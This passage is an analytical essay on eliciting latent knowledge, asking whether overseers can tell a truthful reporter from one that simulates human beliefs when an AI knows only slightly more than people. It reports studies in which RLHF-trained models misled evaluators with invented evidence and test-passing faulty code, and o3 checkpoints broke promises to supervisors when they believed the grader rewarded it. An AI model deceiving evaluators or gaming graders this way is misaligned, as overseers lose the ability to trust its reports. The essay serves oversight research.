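Training can select for appearances in much the same way. Reinforcement learning makes a system more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. If the reward comes from people's judgments, it depends on what they believe the system did. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, recall an early case in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. The people judging it on video sometimes rewarded the hand when it was only in front of the ball, because they thought it had grasped it.

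Lang and Forré propose modeling what the evaluators believe, so that training can attribute their praise to the grasp they thought they saw. A good model of human beliefs could therefore be part of the solution.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how approval training affects people's judgment. The experiment used reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method in which a model learns to produce outputs that people are likely to rate highly. The models had about seven billion parameters, which was small even for the time.

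One task was to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for the choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Wen and colleagues tried two reward signals for this task, one based on people's ratings of similar answers and the other on general preferences between chatbot replies. The second task was to write a program. Evaluators had ten minutes to judge whether it was correct, and they could run it and write their own tests. This task rewarded passing the two simplest tests, which roughly matched how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

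| | Question answering, task-specific reward | Question answering, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (percentage points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' answers hardly became more correct. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance after training. They still used the full three minutes on the reading task, and they spent slightly longer on programs and wrote slightly more tests than before, so they weren't being lazy. The models had learned to invent more convincing evidence, argue more consistently for wrong answers, and write tangled programs that passed the evaluators' tests but failed others. When Wen and colleagues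 rewarded actual correctness instead, the models misled people far less often.

Evaluators in this experiment approve an output when they reach the same verdict as the model, so approval is nearly the same as agreement. Training therefore reduced disagreement by 6 to 14 percentage points, but it also made the evaluators wrong more often. A developer who tracked only the disagreement rate would have thought the training was helping.

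The set-up differs from ELK in ways that have opposing implications. There was no separate predictor, and Wen and colleagues did not show that the models knew the right answers when they argued for wrong ones. The models also influenced people directly through what they wrote, whereas a human-simulating reporter only predicts people's conclusions. People without a time limit had already settled the reading questions, and a larger set of tests could expose the faulty programs, so careful people could catch most of these errors. That may not be true of tampering in the SmartVault.

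*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model follows its grader when the grader and the developer want different things. The problem is much like the tie between the two reporters, because a model that cares about what its grader rewards and one that cares about what its developers intend will behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To separate them, Højmark and colleagues trained copies of a model on made-up documents. One copy would learn, for example, that graders prefer one style of code and the company's leadership another, while a second copy would learn the reverse. If the model's behaviour changes to match the grader's supposed preference, the model is following the grader.

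Højmark and colleagues applied this test to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. Their choices between other authorities, such as users and the company's leadership, changed comparatively little. The trend was clear on some kinds of task and mixed on others, and the researchers don't know why.

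The differences were larger in a test of honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then could finish its task only by breaking the promise. A late version broke it 87% of the time after learning from documents that the grader rewarded finishing the task and that leadership wanted honesty, but 9% of the time when the documents reversed those preferences. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed the same pattern.

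This evidence concerns which kind of behaviour training favours, rather than how often a truthful and a human-simulating reporter would differ. The grader in the documents was an automated program rather than a person with mistaken beliefs, and the conflict was over what to do, not what was true. Højmark and colleagues also had to plant the beliefs that separated the grader from the developer. Even so, the late version's honesty depended heavily on what it thought the grader wanted. If training on a reporter's answers has a similar effect, the reporter could learn to follow the overseers' judgment even on questions where the model already knows the overseers are wrong.

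## Whether people can find and check the cases that differ

To expose a human-simulating reporter, overseers need to find a question that a truthful reporter would answer differently, and then learn which answer is right. The small-gap argument mostly concerns the second step. But the first step gets harder as the knowledge gap shrinks, because fewer such questions exist.

### How many random questions it takes

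Suppose overseers draw questions at random from the kind the reporter will have to answer. If the two kinds of reporter disagree on a share d of them, the chance of meeting at least one disagreement in n questions is

1 − (1 − d)^n

| Disagreement rate (d) | Questions needed for a 95% chance of at least one disagreement |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| One in a million | about 3 million |

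For small d, the number needed is close to 3/d. The argument's sources don't seem to contain this calculation or the ones below about labels, so these are reconstructions too.

The table understates the work involved. A human-simulating reporter gives the answer people expected, so overseers can't spot a disagreement by reading the answers. They have to check every question in the sample carefully, including the thousands on which both reporters would give the same answer. Some checks will also reach the wrong conclusion. If a careful check supports the truthful reporter's answer in a share c of disagreements, the number of questions needed rises to about 3/(dc), or roughly 3,300 when d is 0.1% and c is 0.9.

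Rare disagreements do less harm on average. If every wrong answer is equally harmful, cutting d from 1% to 0.1% makes the average harm ten times smaller and the search ten times longer. That tradeoff may be acceptable for a reporter that answers a few thousand questions in its lifetime, but it is worse for a system in constant use. If 3,000 reliable checks find no disagreements, d is probably below 0.1%, but a reporter that answers a million questions could still be wrong on as many as 1,000 of them.

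Researchers who study rare failures of language models face the same problem. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that if a behaviour is much rarer than one in n, a sample of n will almost always contain no examples of it, so the sample can't distinguish a probability of 10^-10 from one of 10^-20. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), plain sampling is infeasible for probabilities between 10^-5 and 10^-9, yet large-scale use can make such events eventually certain.

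Some methods improve on plain sampling. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from a small set of test queries to a deployment too large to test, assuming that future queries will resemble past ones. But these methods look for outputs that someone can recognise, and *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* requires a formal yes-or-no property of the output itself. A reporter's false "yes" about the diamond is the same output as a true "yes", so someone has to find out whether the diamond is there to tell them apart.

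### Searching where disagreements are likely

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* mentions another option, searching for the rare behaviour directly. Christiano and colleagues describe several techniques that overseers could use for this search, though they propose them mainly for training reporters or vetoing dangerous plans.

One way to find these cases is to train several different reporters and examine the questions on which they conflict. Developers could vary the training data, the network's architecture and the penalties for complexity or slow computation. Suppose one reporter is truthful and another is human-simulating, and that this difference makes them conflict on 0.1% of questions (d = 0.1%), while ordinary mistakes make them conflict on another 1%. One conflict in 11 then comes from the difference overseers are looking for. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one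 such case, overseers would need to check 32 conflicts, compared with nearly 3,000 random questions. The reporters would still have to answer about 2,900 questions to produce those 32 conflicts, but that takes only computer time.

This works only if at least one reporter is truthful. If all of them simulate people, they will agree on the questions that fool people. The Alignment Research Center made this objection to contest entries that proposed selecting reporters that agree with one another. It added that if training tends to produce human-simulating reporters, a vote among reporters will tend to favour them too.

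Christiano and colleagues would therefore treat a plan as dangerous if even one reporter's answer indicates tampering. They reason that a reporter that does well in training and then fails will most likely fail by giving the answer a person would have given. They warn that this reasoning no longer holds if developers reward any of the reporters for alarming answers, or simply for being different.

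But a method can also create differences deliberately. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) presents a machine-learning technique for cases where more than one rule fits the training data. It learns several rules that fit the data equally well but give different answers on new examples, then uses a few extra labels to choose between them. The technique performed substantially better when the data left much about the correct rule undetermined. Forcing reporters to differ does less damage when their disagreements are used to find cases to check than when they are used to veto plans, because a false alarm wastes one check instead of blocking a good plan. The larger problem is that a human-simulating reporter can be modified in an enormous number of ways, so a handful of deliberately different reporters might all be variations on it.

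A 2026 study on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog tested ensembles and other methods for getting truthful answers on tasks that humans can't supervise. The researchers built datasets around three difficulties such methods might face. Ensembles and other new combinations sometimes did better than existing techniques, but no method reliably did well on all three.

Overseers can also compare situations that are almost the same. The Alignment Research Center imagines a series of robberies in which the screen in front of the camera goes up in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames. The ninth and tenth robberies are nearly identical, so a truthful reporter will say that the diamond is gone both times, but a human-simulating reporter will change its answer once people can't see the screen. Overseers who know about the ninth robbery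 have good reason to investigate the tenth.

They do need to know that the two situations are similar. Similar footage isn't enough, because footage of the tenth robbery also looks like footage of a quiet day. They also can't safely rely on similar activity inside the predictor. If the predictor describes the world in something like sentences, a tiny change, such as inserting the word "not", could correspond to a huge change in the vault.

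Comparing a reporter's answers across many cases might reveal that it only predicts human beliefs, even when nobody knows the truth about any one case. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the plans that corrupt the camera through repeated memory access. A truthful reporter gives a 49% chance of tampering and a 1% chance that the vault really protects the diamond. A person who sees a safe-looking diamond considers these two explanations equally likely, so the human-simulating reporter splits the 50% chance of a safe-looking diamond between them, at about 25% each. The person also treats them as alternatives, because either one alone would explain the picture. The human-simulating reporter's answers therefore combine tampering with real protection much less often than the roughly 6% expected if the two were independent, while the truthful reporter's answers show no such pattern.

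A more elaborate reporter could learn to produce the right pattern. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some way of cheating always exists, because otherwise consistency checks would be enough to determine the truth. Training would select for this skill only if it included the checks, so overseers could keep some of them out of training and use them for testing.

### Plans that a person designs to fool other people

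People can create disagreements instead of looking for them. In the proposal from Christiano and colleagues, the trusted operator does this by trying to fool the people watching.

They explain why the operator knows more than an equally clever observer. Suppose people could think of 100 software flaws in the camera if they went looking. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42, and builds a plan around flaw 9. An observer considers flaws 12, 90 and 17, finds no sign of them, and concludes that nobody has tampered with the camera. The operator is no better at spotting flaws, but knows to look for flaw 9 because the plan uses it.

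If the observer examines three of the 100 flaws at random, the plan succeeds 97% of the time. If the predictor detects these tricks, d is also about 97% among the operator's plans, so one plan is enough for a 95% chance of a disagreement. Reaching that chance with ordinary questions would take thousands of them at d = 0.1%. Labeling the plan takes almost no work because the operator already knows the answer.

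This is probably the best test for a reporter that predicts people's first impressions. It also suits the small-gap argument well, because if the AI knows few tricks that people don't, then tricks invented by people cover most of what it could do, though they may still miss the few that matter.

An AI critic could help people find more of these cases. Christiano and colleagues suggest training one to point out how a person's confident answer might be wrong. They expect this to be fairly easy for a system that can predict what will happen and what people will think, since it must understand how people reason. The critic doesn't always need to be right, because people can leave out of the training data any question it makes them unsure about, or check that question more carefully, as long as they remain confident about enough of the others. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that a sophisticated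 enough critic might make a person doubt anything, and they would want a safeguard against that, such as debate. They don't estimate how many mistakes a critic would miss.

### What a careful check can consist of

Lang and Forré distinguish two reasons people misjudge what an AI has done. People may not have seen everything that happened, or they may have seen it all but been unable to work out what it meant. A check that solves one problem may not help with the other.

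When the problem is missing information, overseers can wait for the outcome. For example, a robber's fake screen may rip a week later and show the empty pedestal behind it. The overseers then know that a reporter that answered "safe" was wrong, and they can use the case as a test or a training example. This doesn't help the diamond's owner, so waiting is most useful for practice runs and other situations where people can tolerate the loss. It fails if nobody ever discovers the trick.

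People can also check some cases by looking directly. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes a weather station whose wind gauge has jammed and always shows no wind. Anyone relying on its reports would be misled, but could check them against a second station nearby. The paper's other example is Neptune, whose position astronomers had inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. In 1846 Johann Galle pointed a telescope at the predicted spot and found the planet about one degree away. In the SmartVault, a guard can walk in and examine the pedestal. Christiano and colleagues worry about a system powerful enough to incapacitate the guard and write the report itself, but an AI with only a small lead over people is less likely to do that.

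Seeing the data won't help people who can't interpret it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes a drone that sends its operators every reading from its laser scanner. The operators see only a cloud of points, but the drone can infer the shapes of nearby objects from the same data. Overseers in this position need experts to interpret the data. An engineer can judge whether a program is correct by reading it line by line, but may still miss a subtle bug. More time often helps. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, people with ten minutes per program accepted many faulty ones that a larger set of tests could expose.

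The remaining option is to follow an explanation. An observer who would never have thought of flaw 9 can confirm that the plan uses it once the operator points it out. This is much quicker than examining all 100 flaws, but somebody has to know the explanation and be willing to give it. We assume the operator is trustworthy, but if the explanation comes from an AI, people also have to consider whether they accept it because it is correct or because it is persuasive.

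All four kinds of check can succeed when the gap is small, so premise 3 is plausible for many questions. This doesn't establish how often they succeed, and an average success rate across questions could hide a type of trick that the checks nearly always miss.

### What training on the results rewards

Suppose overseers check every question in the training set and use the results as labels. When both reporters give the same answer, the label cannot separate them. When they disagree, it matches the truthful reporter in a share c of cases and the human-simulating one in the remaining 1 − c. The truthful reporter's lead in accuracy on the labels is therefore

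dc − d(1 − c) = d(2c − 1)

If d is 2% and c is 0.9, the truthful reporter's lead is 1.6 percentage points. Out of 10,000 questions, the reporters disagree on 200, and the labels match the truthful reporter on 180 of these and the human-simulating reporter on 20. If c is 0.5, both reporters match the labels equally often, and if c is lower, the human-simulating reporter matches them more often.

The value of c depends on how often the model is wrong compared with its overseers, as well as on how accurate the checks are. Even a perfect check counts against the truthful reporter when only the overseers' first answer was right, so c can be close to 0.5 if the model makes about as many mistakes as its overseers.

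Partial checking creates another trap. Suppose overseers check only a share s of the disagreements and leave their first answers as labels on the rest. Every unchecked disagreement then counts in favour of the human-simulating reporter, and the truthful reporter's lead falls to

d(2sc − 1)

When c is 0.9, the truthful reporter leads only if overseers check more than about 56% of the disagreements. Adding a few hundred carefully checked answers to a huge set of quick ones may therefore achieve little. Overseers would do better to train only on the questions they have checked, or to give those answers much more weight.

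Even careful checks leave some wrong labels, and systematic mistakes favour a reporter that predicts human beliefs. Christiano and colleagues discuss how many labelling errors a developer could tolerate if training on perfect labels would produce the truthful reporter.

They say this margin for error depends on how much data the reporter needs. If it can learn from 10,000 examples, any error rate well below one in 10,000 is tolerable, since the training set will probably contain no errors. If it needs a billion, the rate has to be around one in a billion. They fear the hard cases will need a lot of data, because the truthful reporter is complicated in those cases. They think an error rate of one in a billion could be achievable with enough care and paranoia, but that taking such care over every label would be too expensive.

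They suggest several ways to economise:

- penalise an answer only when a person is confident that another answer is clearly better
- use methods that learn from fewer examples, provided these don't themselves favour human simulation
- find the few labels with the most influence on the reporter's answers to confusing questions, then check those labels again or throw them out

The example above has 20 wrong labels in 10,000, far too many by this standard. Suppose overseers discard every question they still feel unsure about, and this lowers d to 0.5% but raises c to 0.99. The truthful reporter's lead over the human-simulating one shrinks from 1.6 points to 0.49, but the expected number of wrong labels in 10,000 also falls, from 20 to 0.5. Whether discarding those questions is an improvement depends on what else training might produce.

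### The upgraded simulator

So far, the only alternative to the truthful reporter has been one that predicts what people believe at first sight. Christiano and colleagues reject the human-operator proposal because training could produce a more capable alternative, one that does "better inference in the human Bayes net". This reporter uses the same concepts as people but reasons with them more thoroughly.

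Their argument starts from the plan that exploits flaw 9. A reporter that copies the observer's reasoning misses the trick, and the operator's label exposes the mistake. But the observer could follow every step of the trick if the operator explained it, so people already know everything needed to recognise it.

Suppose a reporter works like a tireless observer and checks for all 100 flaws. It finds flaw 9 and gives the operator's answer. Like the simpler simulator, it never looks up the predictor's conclusion about the diamond. It doesn't need to reason perfectly, which would be impossible in practice. For example, if a plan depended on breaking a strong code, no reporter could be expected to work out the hidden message.

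Christiano and colleagues argue that such a reporter may catch every trick invented by people that the truthful reporter catches. If the predictor correctly forecast that the camera would show an undisturbed diamond, it must have identified the flaw that the operator used. A reporter that reasons with human concepts as well as the predictor does can identify it too. If the predictor missed the flaw, the truthful reporter also gives the wrong answer. Either way, the operator's labels do not favour the truthful reporter.

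The tireless observer and the truthful reporter give different answers when a stronger AI runs the vault. The AI might know a fact about transistors that lets it corrupt the computer's memory under conditions that look harmless to people. No amount of reasoning with human concepts reveals this trick, because those concepts don't include the relevant physics. The tireless observer would call the diamond safe while the truthful reporter would say it is gone, and nothing in training would have warned anyone about the difference.

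The same objection applies to every kind of check described above, because an upgraded simulator predicts the check's conclusion, right or wrong. Suppose again that d is 2% and c is 0.9, and that the model is right about all 10,000 questions in the training set while people are wrong at first sight about 200:

| Reporter | Labels matched | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Human-simulating (first sight) | 9,820 | 200 |
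| Truthful | 9,980 | 0 |
| Upgraded simulator | 10,000 | 20 |

The upgraded simulator is wrong on a share d(1 − c) of the questions, or 0.2%. It also matches the labels more often than the truthful reporter does, by the same 0.2 percentage points, because it repeats all 20 of the checkers' mistakes. Careful checking therefore eliminates the simple simulator but gives the upgraded one a higher score than the truthful reporter. Reducing the number of wrong labels shrinks this difference, and with perfect checks the two would score the same.

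*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves a general version of this. If the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a pattern that a system can learn, every "robustly capable" system simulates the evaluator. A second theorem covers evaluators who make no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. Training may still produce a simulator in that case if it doesn't favour any of the systems that do equally well. "Robustly capable" is a demanding condition because it requires the best possible answers under every change in circumstances. A real reporter might not learn a complicated pattern that affects only 20 labels in 10,000. The first theorem shows what perfect optimisation would lead to, but not how strongly ordinary training pushes in that direction.

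### Testing with a better check than the one used in training

The checks used in training can't expose an upgraded simulator, since it predicts their results. Overseers could hold a better check in reserve. For example, they might train a reporter on the conclusions of engineers who spend an hour on each program, then test it on programs that a larger team has studied for a month. A reporter that had learned to predict the one-hour conclusions would repeat mistakes the larger team had found. Christiano and colleagues similarly recommend testing methods that use weak training data against stronger overseers whom the developers have held back.

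Passing such a test is less informative than failing it. The Alignment Research Center considers a series of overseers, each more careful than the last, and a reporter trained on the judgments of the first N. The reporter might learn to predict an overseer more careful than any of those N. It would then pass a test by overseer N + 1, and perhaps by several more, but still miss whatever the overseer it predicts would miss.

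Developers could also tell the reporter how careful each labeler was. The reporter might then learn how answers change as oversight improves, and developers could later ask it for the answer an ideal overseer would give. The Alignment Research Center objected that the reporter may just learn which process produced the labels at each level of care. Nobody can say how it will respond to a level that never occurred in training.

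*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* tested a form of this idea on one-digit addition. A language model had to say whether a user's answer was correct. It earned one point for rejecting a wrong answer and between 0.5 and 1.5 points for accepting one, depending on how "suggestible" the evaluator was, which the prompt stated. When the researchers set suggestibility to zero after training, a level the model had never seen, it accepted 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without descriptions of the evaluator's suggestibility. Training with randomly shuffled descriptions did not give this benefit.

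So a model can sometimes extrapolate to a stricter evaluator than any it has encountered. But the results varied a lot, and three of the nine training runs failed to stop the model from habitually agreeing with the user. One-digit sums are also an easy test, because the descriptions covered a range of evaluators who differed in one simple way. An overseer who understands unfamiliar physics differs from an ordinary one in much less obvious ways.

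### Whether the remaining errors matter while the gap is small

Defenders of the small-gap argument can accept all of this and reply that an upgraded simulator is good enough for now. In the example, it gives one wrong answer in 500, compared with one in 50 for the simple simulator. If d were 0.1%, it would be wrong once in 10,000 questions. It also saves overseers much of the checking, because it predicts what they would have found.

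For ordinary questions this reply is sound, because rarer disagreements and better checks multiply together to make errors very rare.

The reply is weaker for plans that a search has picked because they look good, since the search can make the remaining errors more common among the plans it picks. Suppose that in the earlier vault example, 100 plans protect the diamond and 100 fake the footage. If careful checks catch 90 of the fakes, 10 of the 110 plans that pass are fakes, or about 9%. To bring that down to 1%, the checks would have to catch 99 of the 100. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) study the same problem in systems that learn what to reward, in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. They prove that a low enough average error guarantees good behaviour in the worst case. But an error rate that looks low on the original data can still lead to very bad results, because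 optimisation changes which situations come up.

Repeated attempts make this worse. Suppose the vault cannot protect the diamond, so every good-looking plan is a fake, and each has an independent 10% chance of passing the check. If overseers reject each fake they catch and ask for another plan, there is a more than 50% chance that a fake will pass within seven attempts. Overseers can limit this risk by stopping the search when they catch a fake and finding out what went wrong.

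People can also choose checks that the plan has little power to affect. A search that can try thousands of ways to alter the footage may eventually find one that no amount of studying the footage would reveal. But this won't help the plan pass if a guard then walks in and picks up the diamond. As long as the AI is too weak to interfere with the guard, an upgraded simulator trained on such inspections will make few errors for the search to exploit.

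## Whether training near human level favours truthful reporting

Even with perfect checks, an upgraded simulator would score as well as the truthful reporter. The second theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* covers such ties, but it assumes that training doesn't favour any one of several equally capable systems. Real training does favour some systems, because networks learn some patterns more easily than others, a tendency researchers call inductive bias.

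A small knowledge gap could also favour truthful reporting during training. If the predictor uses nearly the same concepts as people, reporting its conclusions may be simpler than simulating a person. Training that favours simple solutions would then produce the truthful reporter without anyone having to catch a simulator.

Developers can also strengthen such a preference deliberately. Regularisation adds a penalty to the training loss for some property of the network, such as large parameters:

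total loss = error on the labels + λ × penalty

The number λ sets the weight of the penalty. Christiano and colleagues turn to regularisation after concluding that better training data would not be enough in the worst case. Google DeepMind researchers draw the same lesson from Christiano and colleagues' report in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025).

If both reporters match the labels equally well, training favours the one with the lower penalty, however small the difference. Otherwise, the difference in penalty has to outweigh the effect of the labelling errors. In the earlier example, the upgraded simulator matched 20 more labels out of 10,000 than the truthful reporter, so its average error was 0.002 lower if each mismatch counts as one. Training then favours the truthful reporter only if its penalty, multiplied by λ, is lower by more than 0.002. Developers can't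 just raise λ until this happens, because a very strong preference for simplicity would also rule out any reporter detailed enough to be right.

### What each reporter has to contain

A human-simulating reporter needs a person's full model of the world, a way to reason with it, and a way to extract the predicted footage from the predictor. A truthful reporter needs a rule for finding each human concept in the predictor's internal state. It doesn't need to model how the concepts affect one another, because the predictor has already computed what happened. For example, reporting whether the diamond is in the vault requires finding the diamond and the vault in that state, but not modelling how thieves behave or what a covered camera shows.

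If the predictor's concepts are close to human ones, each rule may be very short. The rules get longer as the concepts diverge, while the person's picture of the world stays the same size. Christiano and colleagues imagine asking how many people are in a room. A predictor might represent the room as solid bodies, molecules, atoms or fields, and with each step it gets harder to specify which parts make up a person. They see no obvious limit to how complicated translation could become, though they acknowledge that this example is unrealistic and that the physical world has only finite complexity.

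Which reporter is simpler depends on how many parameters the truthful reporter needs to find each concept. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the simulator needs a million parameters to specify a person's picture of the world and how the person reasons with it, and that the person uses 10,000 concepts. If the truthful reporter needs 10 parameters per concept, it uses 100,000 in total and is ten times simpler than the simulator. At 100 parameters per concept they tie, and at 1,000 the simulator is ten times simpler.

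Developers can delay the reversal by training a separate reporter for a single question. A truthful reporter that only has to find diamonds needs one or two rules, but a simulator still needs most of the person's knowledge, since almost any of it could affect the person's conclusion. In the invented example, a rule for one concept could take up to a million parameters before the simulator became simpler. A reliable answer to even one question might be useful, because developers could require a more general reporter to agree with it. Christiano and colleagues still expect the simulator to become simpler eventually if the predictor keeps growing.

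### A difference in concepts is not a knowledge gap

The knowledge gap is a share of questions, but the difficulty of translating the predictor's answers depends on how it represents them. A truthful reporter may be easy to learn despite a large gap if the predictor has a private sensor but represents what it learns in familiar terms. A predictor that agrees with people on almost every question may still be hard to translate if it reached its answers by an unfamiliar route. Christiano and colleagues give the example of an AI that makes forecasts about society using principles about how ideas spread, without ever representing what individual people believe or want.

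They worry most about mismatches too messy to describe as a higher or lower level of abstraction. They also find it plausible that translation is already complicated for existing networks. The simplicity argument therefore also has to assume that systems which know only slightly more than people represent the world much as people do. Training on human text gives some reason to expect this of language models, at least on subjects that people write about.

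Better checks could also change the comparison. An upgraded simulator has to predict overseers who have better tools and more knowledge, so it may be more complicated than a reporter that predicts first impressions. Christiano once considered taking this further by having AI assistants devise increasingly ingenious ways of observing the world, until simulating the overseers became harder than telling the truth. But a simulator might not need to model the assistants' methods in detail. It could learn a rough limit on what they can detect and assume that they detect everything up to that limit. Christiano suspected that the approach would either work completely or give the truthful reporter only a modest, fixed advantage.

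### The Game of Life

Christiano and colleagues work through the comparison in John Conway's Game of Life, a simple artificial world made up of a grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. All other cells are dead at the next step.

The predictor knows these rules and tracks individual cells. The people in this world can't see cells. They see only how many are alive in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, and they explain the changing counts in terms of objects:

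| Object | Live cells | Behaviour | How often an "Active" region produces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | Stays still | 5% of steps |
| B | 3 | Moves back and forth | 3% of steps |
| C | 6 to 8 | Flickers | 1% of steps |
| D | 5 | Moves diagonally | 2% of steps |
| E | 13 | Moves horizontally or vertically | 0.1% of steps |

"Active" is a catch-all term for regions that grow and shrink in ways people can't explain. To work out what is happening, a person considers possible histories of these objects, discards those that would have produced different counts, and adjusts the probabilities of the rest. The predictor does the same with histories of cells.

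Suppose someone asks whether there is a D at a certain place and time. The truthful reporter looks up the cell pattern for a D, a five-cell pattern called a glider, and adds up the probabilities of all the predictor's histories that have a glider there. The human-simulating reporter turns each history into counts, works out what a person would infer from them, and reports how likely the person would think a D was. The two answers differ when some other arrangement of cells produces the counts that people associate with a D.

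Christiano and colleagues assume that the other parts of the two reporters have short descriptions. The main difference in complexity is then between a dictionary of cell patterns and the person's knowledge of how objects behave. A glider fits in a three-by-three square, so its dictionary entry needs only nine yes-or-no values, not counting its other orientations and phases. The person's knowledge of a D has to include its size, its movement and how often it appears. With objects this small, the dictionary could easily be simpler than the person's knowledge.

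Suppose the moving object fills a square of 1,000 by 1,000 cells. Its dictionary entry may need a million values, while the person's description needs little more than a larger number for the size. The dictionary grows in proportion to the number of cells in the objects, but the description of their behaviour grows more slowly, so past some size simulating a person is simpler than using the dictionary. It may also be faster, since finding a pattern requires checking every cell, whereas people reason from counts that Christiano and colleagues assume get coarser as the objects grow.

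The rules of the Game of Life are the same in both cases. Translation has become difficult because a human concept now corresponds to many more of the predictor's variables, even though the predictor's laws are no harder to describe.

But a dictionary might not have to list every cell. "The smallest pattern that travels diagonally" picks out the glider, and a reporter could search for a pattern that fits. Christiano and colleagues discuss the same idea for diamonds. A reporter could look for something in the predictor that is rare, hard and sparkly and occurs in the earth's mantle, rather than for a specified arrangement of quarks. A few facts may be enough to identify a diamond, so the description could be much shorter than one of everything a person knows about the world. But "whatever makes people believe they are looking at a diamond" may fit the same facts, and the developers would need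 a simple way to exclude it.

### Penalising slow answers

Developers could penalise computation time instead of complexity. Even to answer one question, a simulator has to work out what a person would conclude from the footage, whereas a truthful reporter can reuse the predictor's reasoning. This advantage may last as systems grow, because a larger predictor does more reasoning that the truthful reporter can reuse, although finding the relevant parts also takes longer.

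In the earlier example of a camera with 100 possible software flaws, the tireless observer must check for all of them, while the truthful reporter only has to look up the one the predictor has identified. If training penalises slow answers, the operator's trick may favour the truthful reporter after all. For practical use, Christiano and colleagues recommend training on cases like this, which are hard to work out from the footage but easy for a reporter that knows what happened.

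They find this more promising than penalising complexity, but it fails if the training questions are so easy that a simulator can answer them quickly. Extremely hard questions may not help either, since a coded message could defeat both reporters.

A further proposal penalises the reporter for all of the predictor's computation that it relies on. The truthful reporter can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out that the diamond is gone, while the simulator needs the full footage. But training with this penalty could also produce a reporter that stops as soon as it can determine either the truth or what people will believe. Suppose a robber tampers with the camera first and will take the diamond only if nobody can notice. After the tampering, it is already clear that people will believe the diamond is safe, so this reporter would answer "safe" even though the robber has not yet decided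 whether to take it.

### When the predictor already contains a model of people

A capable predictor probably already has a model of people, because people influence much of what it has to forecast. Language models, for example, learn largely by predicting what people write. A reporter could find and use this model, whereas the discussion so far has assumed that the simulator must build its own.

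In the invented example, suppose this takes 5,000 parameters instead of a million. To match that, the truthful reporter would have to find each of its 10,000 concepts with an average of half a parameter. Training would almost certainly not favour it, even if the predictor's concepts were nearly the same as ours. This is a serious objection to the claim that a small gap favours truthful reporting.

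Christiano and colleagues think such reuse is almost inevitable if developers train the predictor and the reporter together. It was the main example in some of Christiano's earlier writing, but they set it aside in their report because blocking reuse would not be enough. When translation is complicated, a reporter can still do better by learning its own simulation of people, and a method that prevents this has to rely on something other than simplicity. Such a method would probably also work against a borrowed model. They also prefer the self-built simulator as an example because it is easier to explain and applies in any field, even if the predictor hasn't learned about people.

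That is a good reason for choosing which problem to study, but it doesn't make the simplicity argument work near human level. A simulator that builds its own model of people is simpler than a truthful reporter only once translation has become complex, but one that reuses the predictor's model might be simpler from the start.

The best response may be that translation can also make the whole system simpler. Christiano pointed out in an earlier version of the comparison that the predictor's model of the world, together with a dictionary linking it to human concepts, already implies most of a person's picture of the world. A system that has to model people anyway might save parameters by learning the dictionary and deriving the human model from it. Christiano found it very plausible that the simulator would still be simpler, but wasn't confident of this and called the argument shaky.

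In the 2021 report, Christiano and colleagues doubt that having people inside the predictor makes the problem easier. One of their proposals favours reporters that work with only a few possible predictors. A truthful reporter depends on many details of its predictor, so its parameters also help to describe that predictor. A simulator needs only the footage, so it would work with almost any predictor. But both reporters describe how people answer questions, so both help equally to describe the people inside the predictor. The truthful reporter can gain an advantage only by helping to describe the rest of the predictor.

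Developers could try to stop the reporter from using the predictor's model of people. Christiano and colleagues expect a reporter that shares less with the predictor to need more training data. That would lower the rate of labelling errors developers can tolerate.

### A search for a few truth-like features

In 2022, Collin Burns proposed using the network's internal structure to find the truth without human labels. Burns was the first author of *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), which introduced a method called contrast-consistent search. The method gives a language model the same question twice, once with "Yes" attached as the answer and once with "No". A small added component, called a probe, turns the network's internal activity in the two cases into probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that the answer is true. Training adjusts the probe to minimise

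[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second is zero only when the probe assigns one of the answers a probability of zero. Without the second term, a probe could make the first term zero by answering 50% to everything.

Burns hoped that methods of this kind could be extended to systems that know more than people. Such a system might represent "what is true" and "what a human would say" as separate features of its internal activity. It would be unlikely to represent what Bill Gates in particular would say unless the prompt made that relevant. If only a few features behave like truth, researchers could find them all by repeatedly searching for one that is uncorrelated with those already found. Identifying the truth feature among eight candidates would take three bits of information.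 Burns usually imagined needing one to three bits, but thought that even ten, enough for 1,024 candidates, would probably make little difference.

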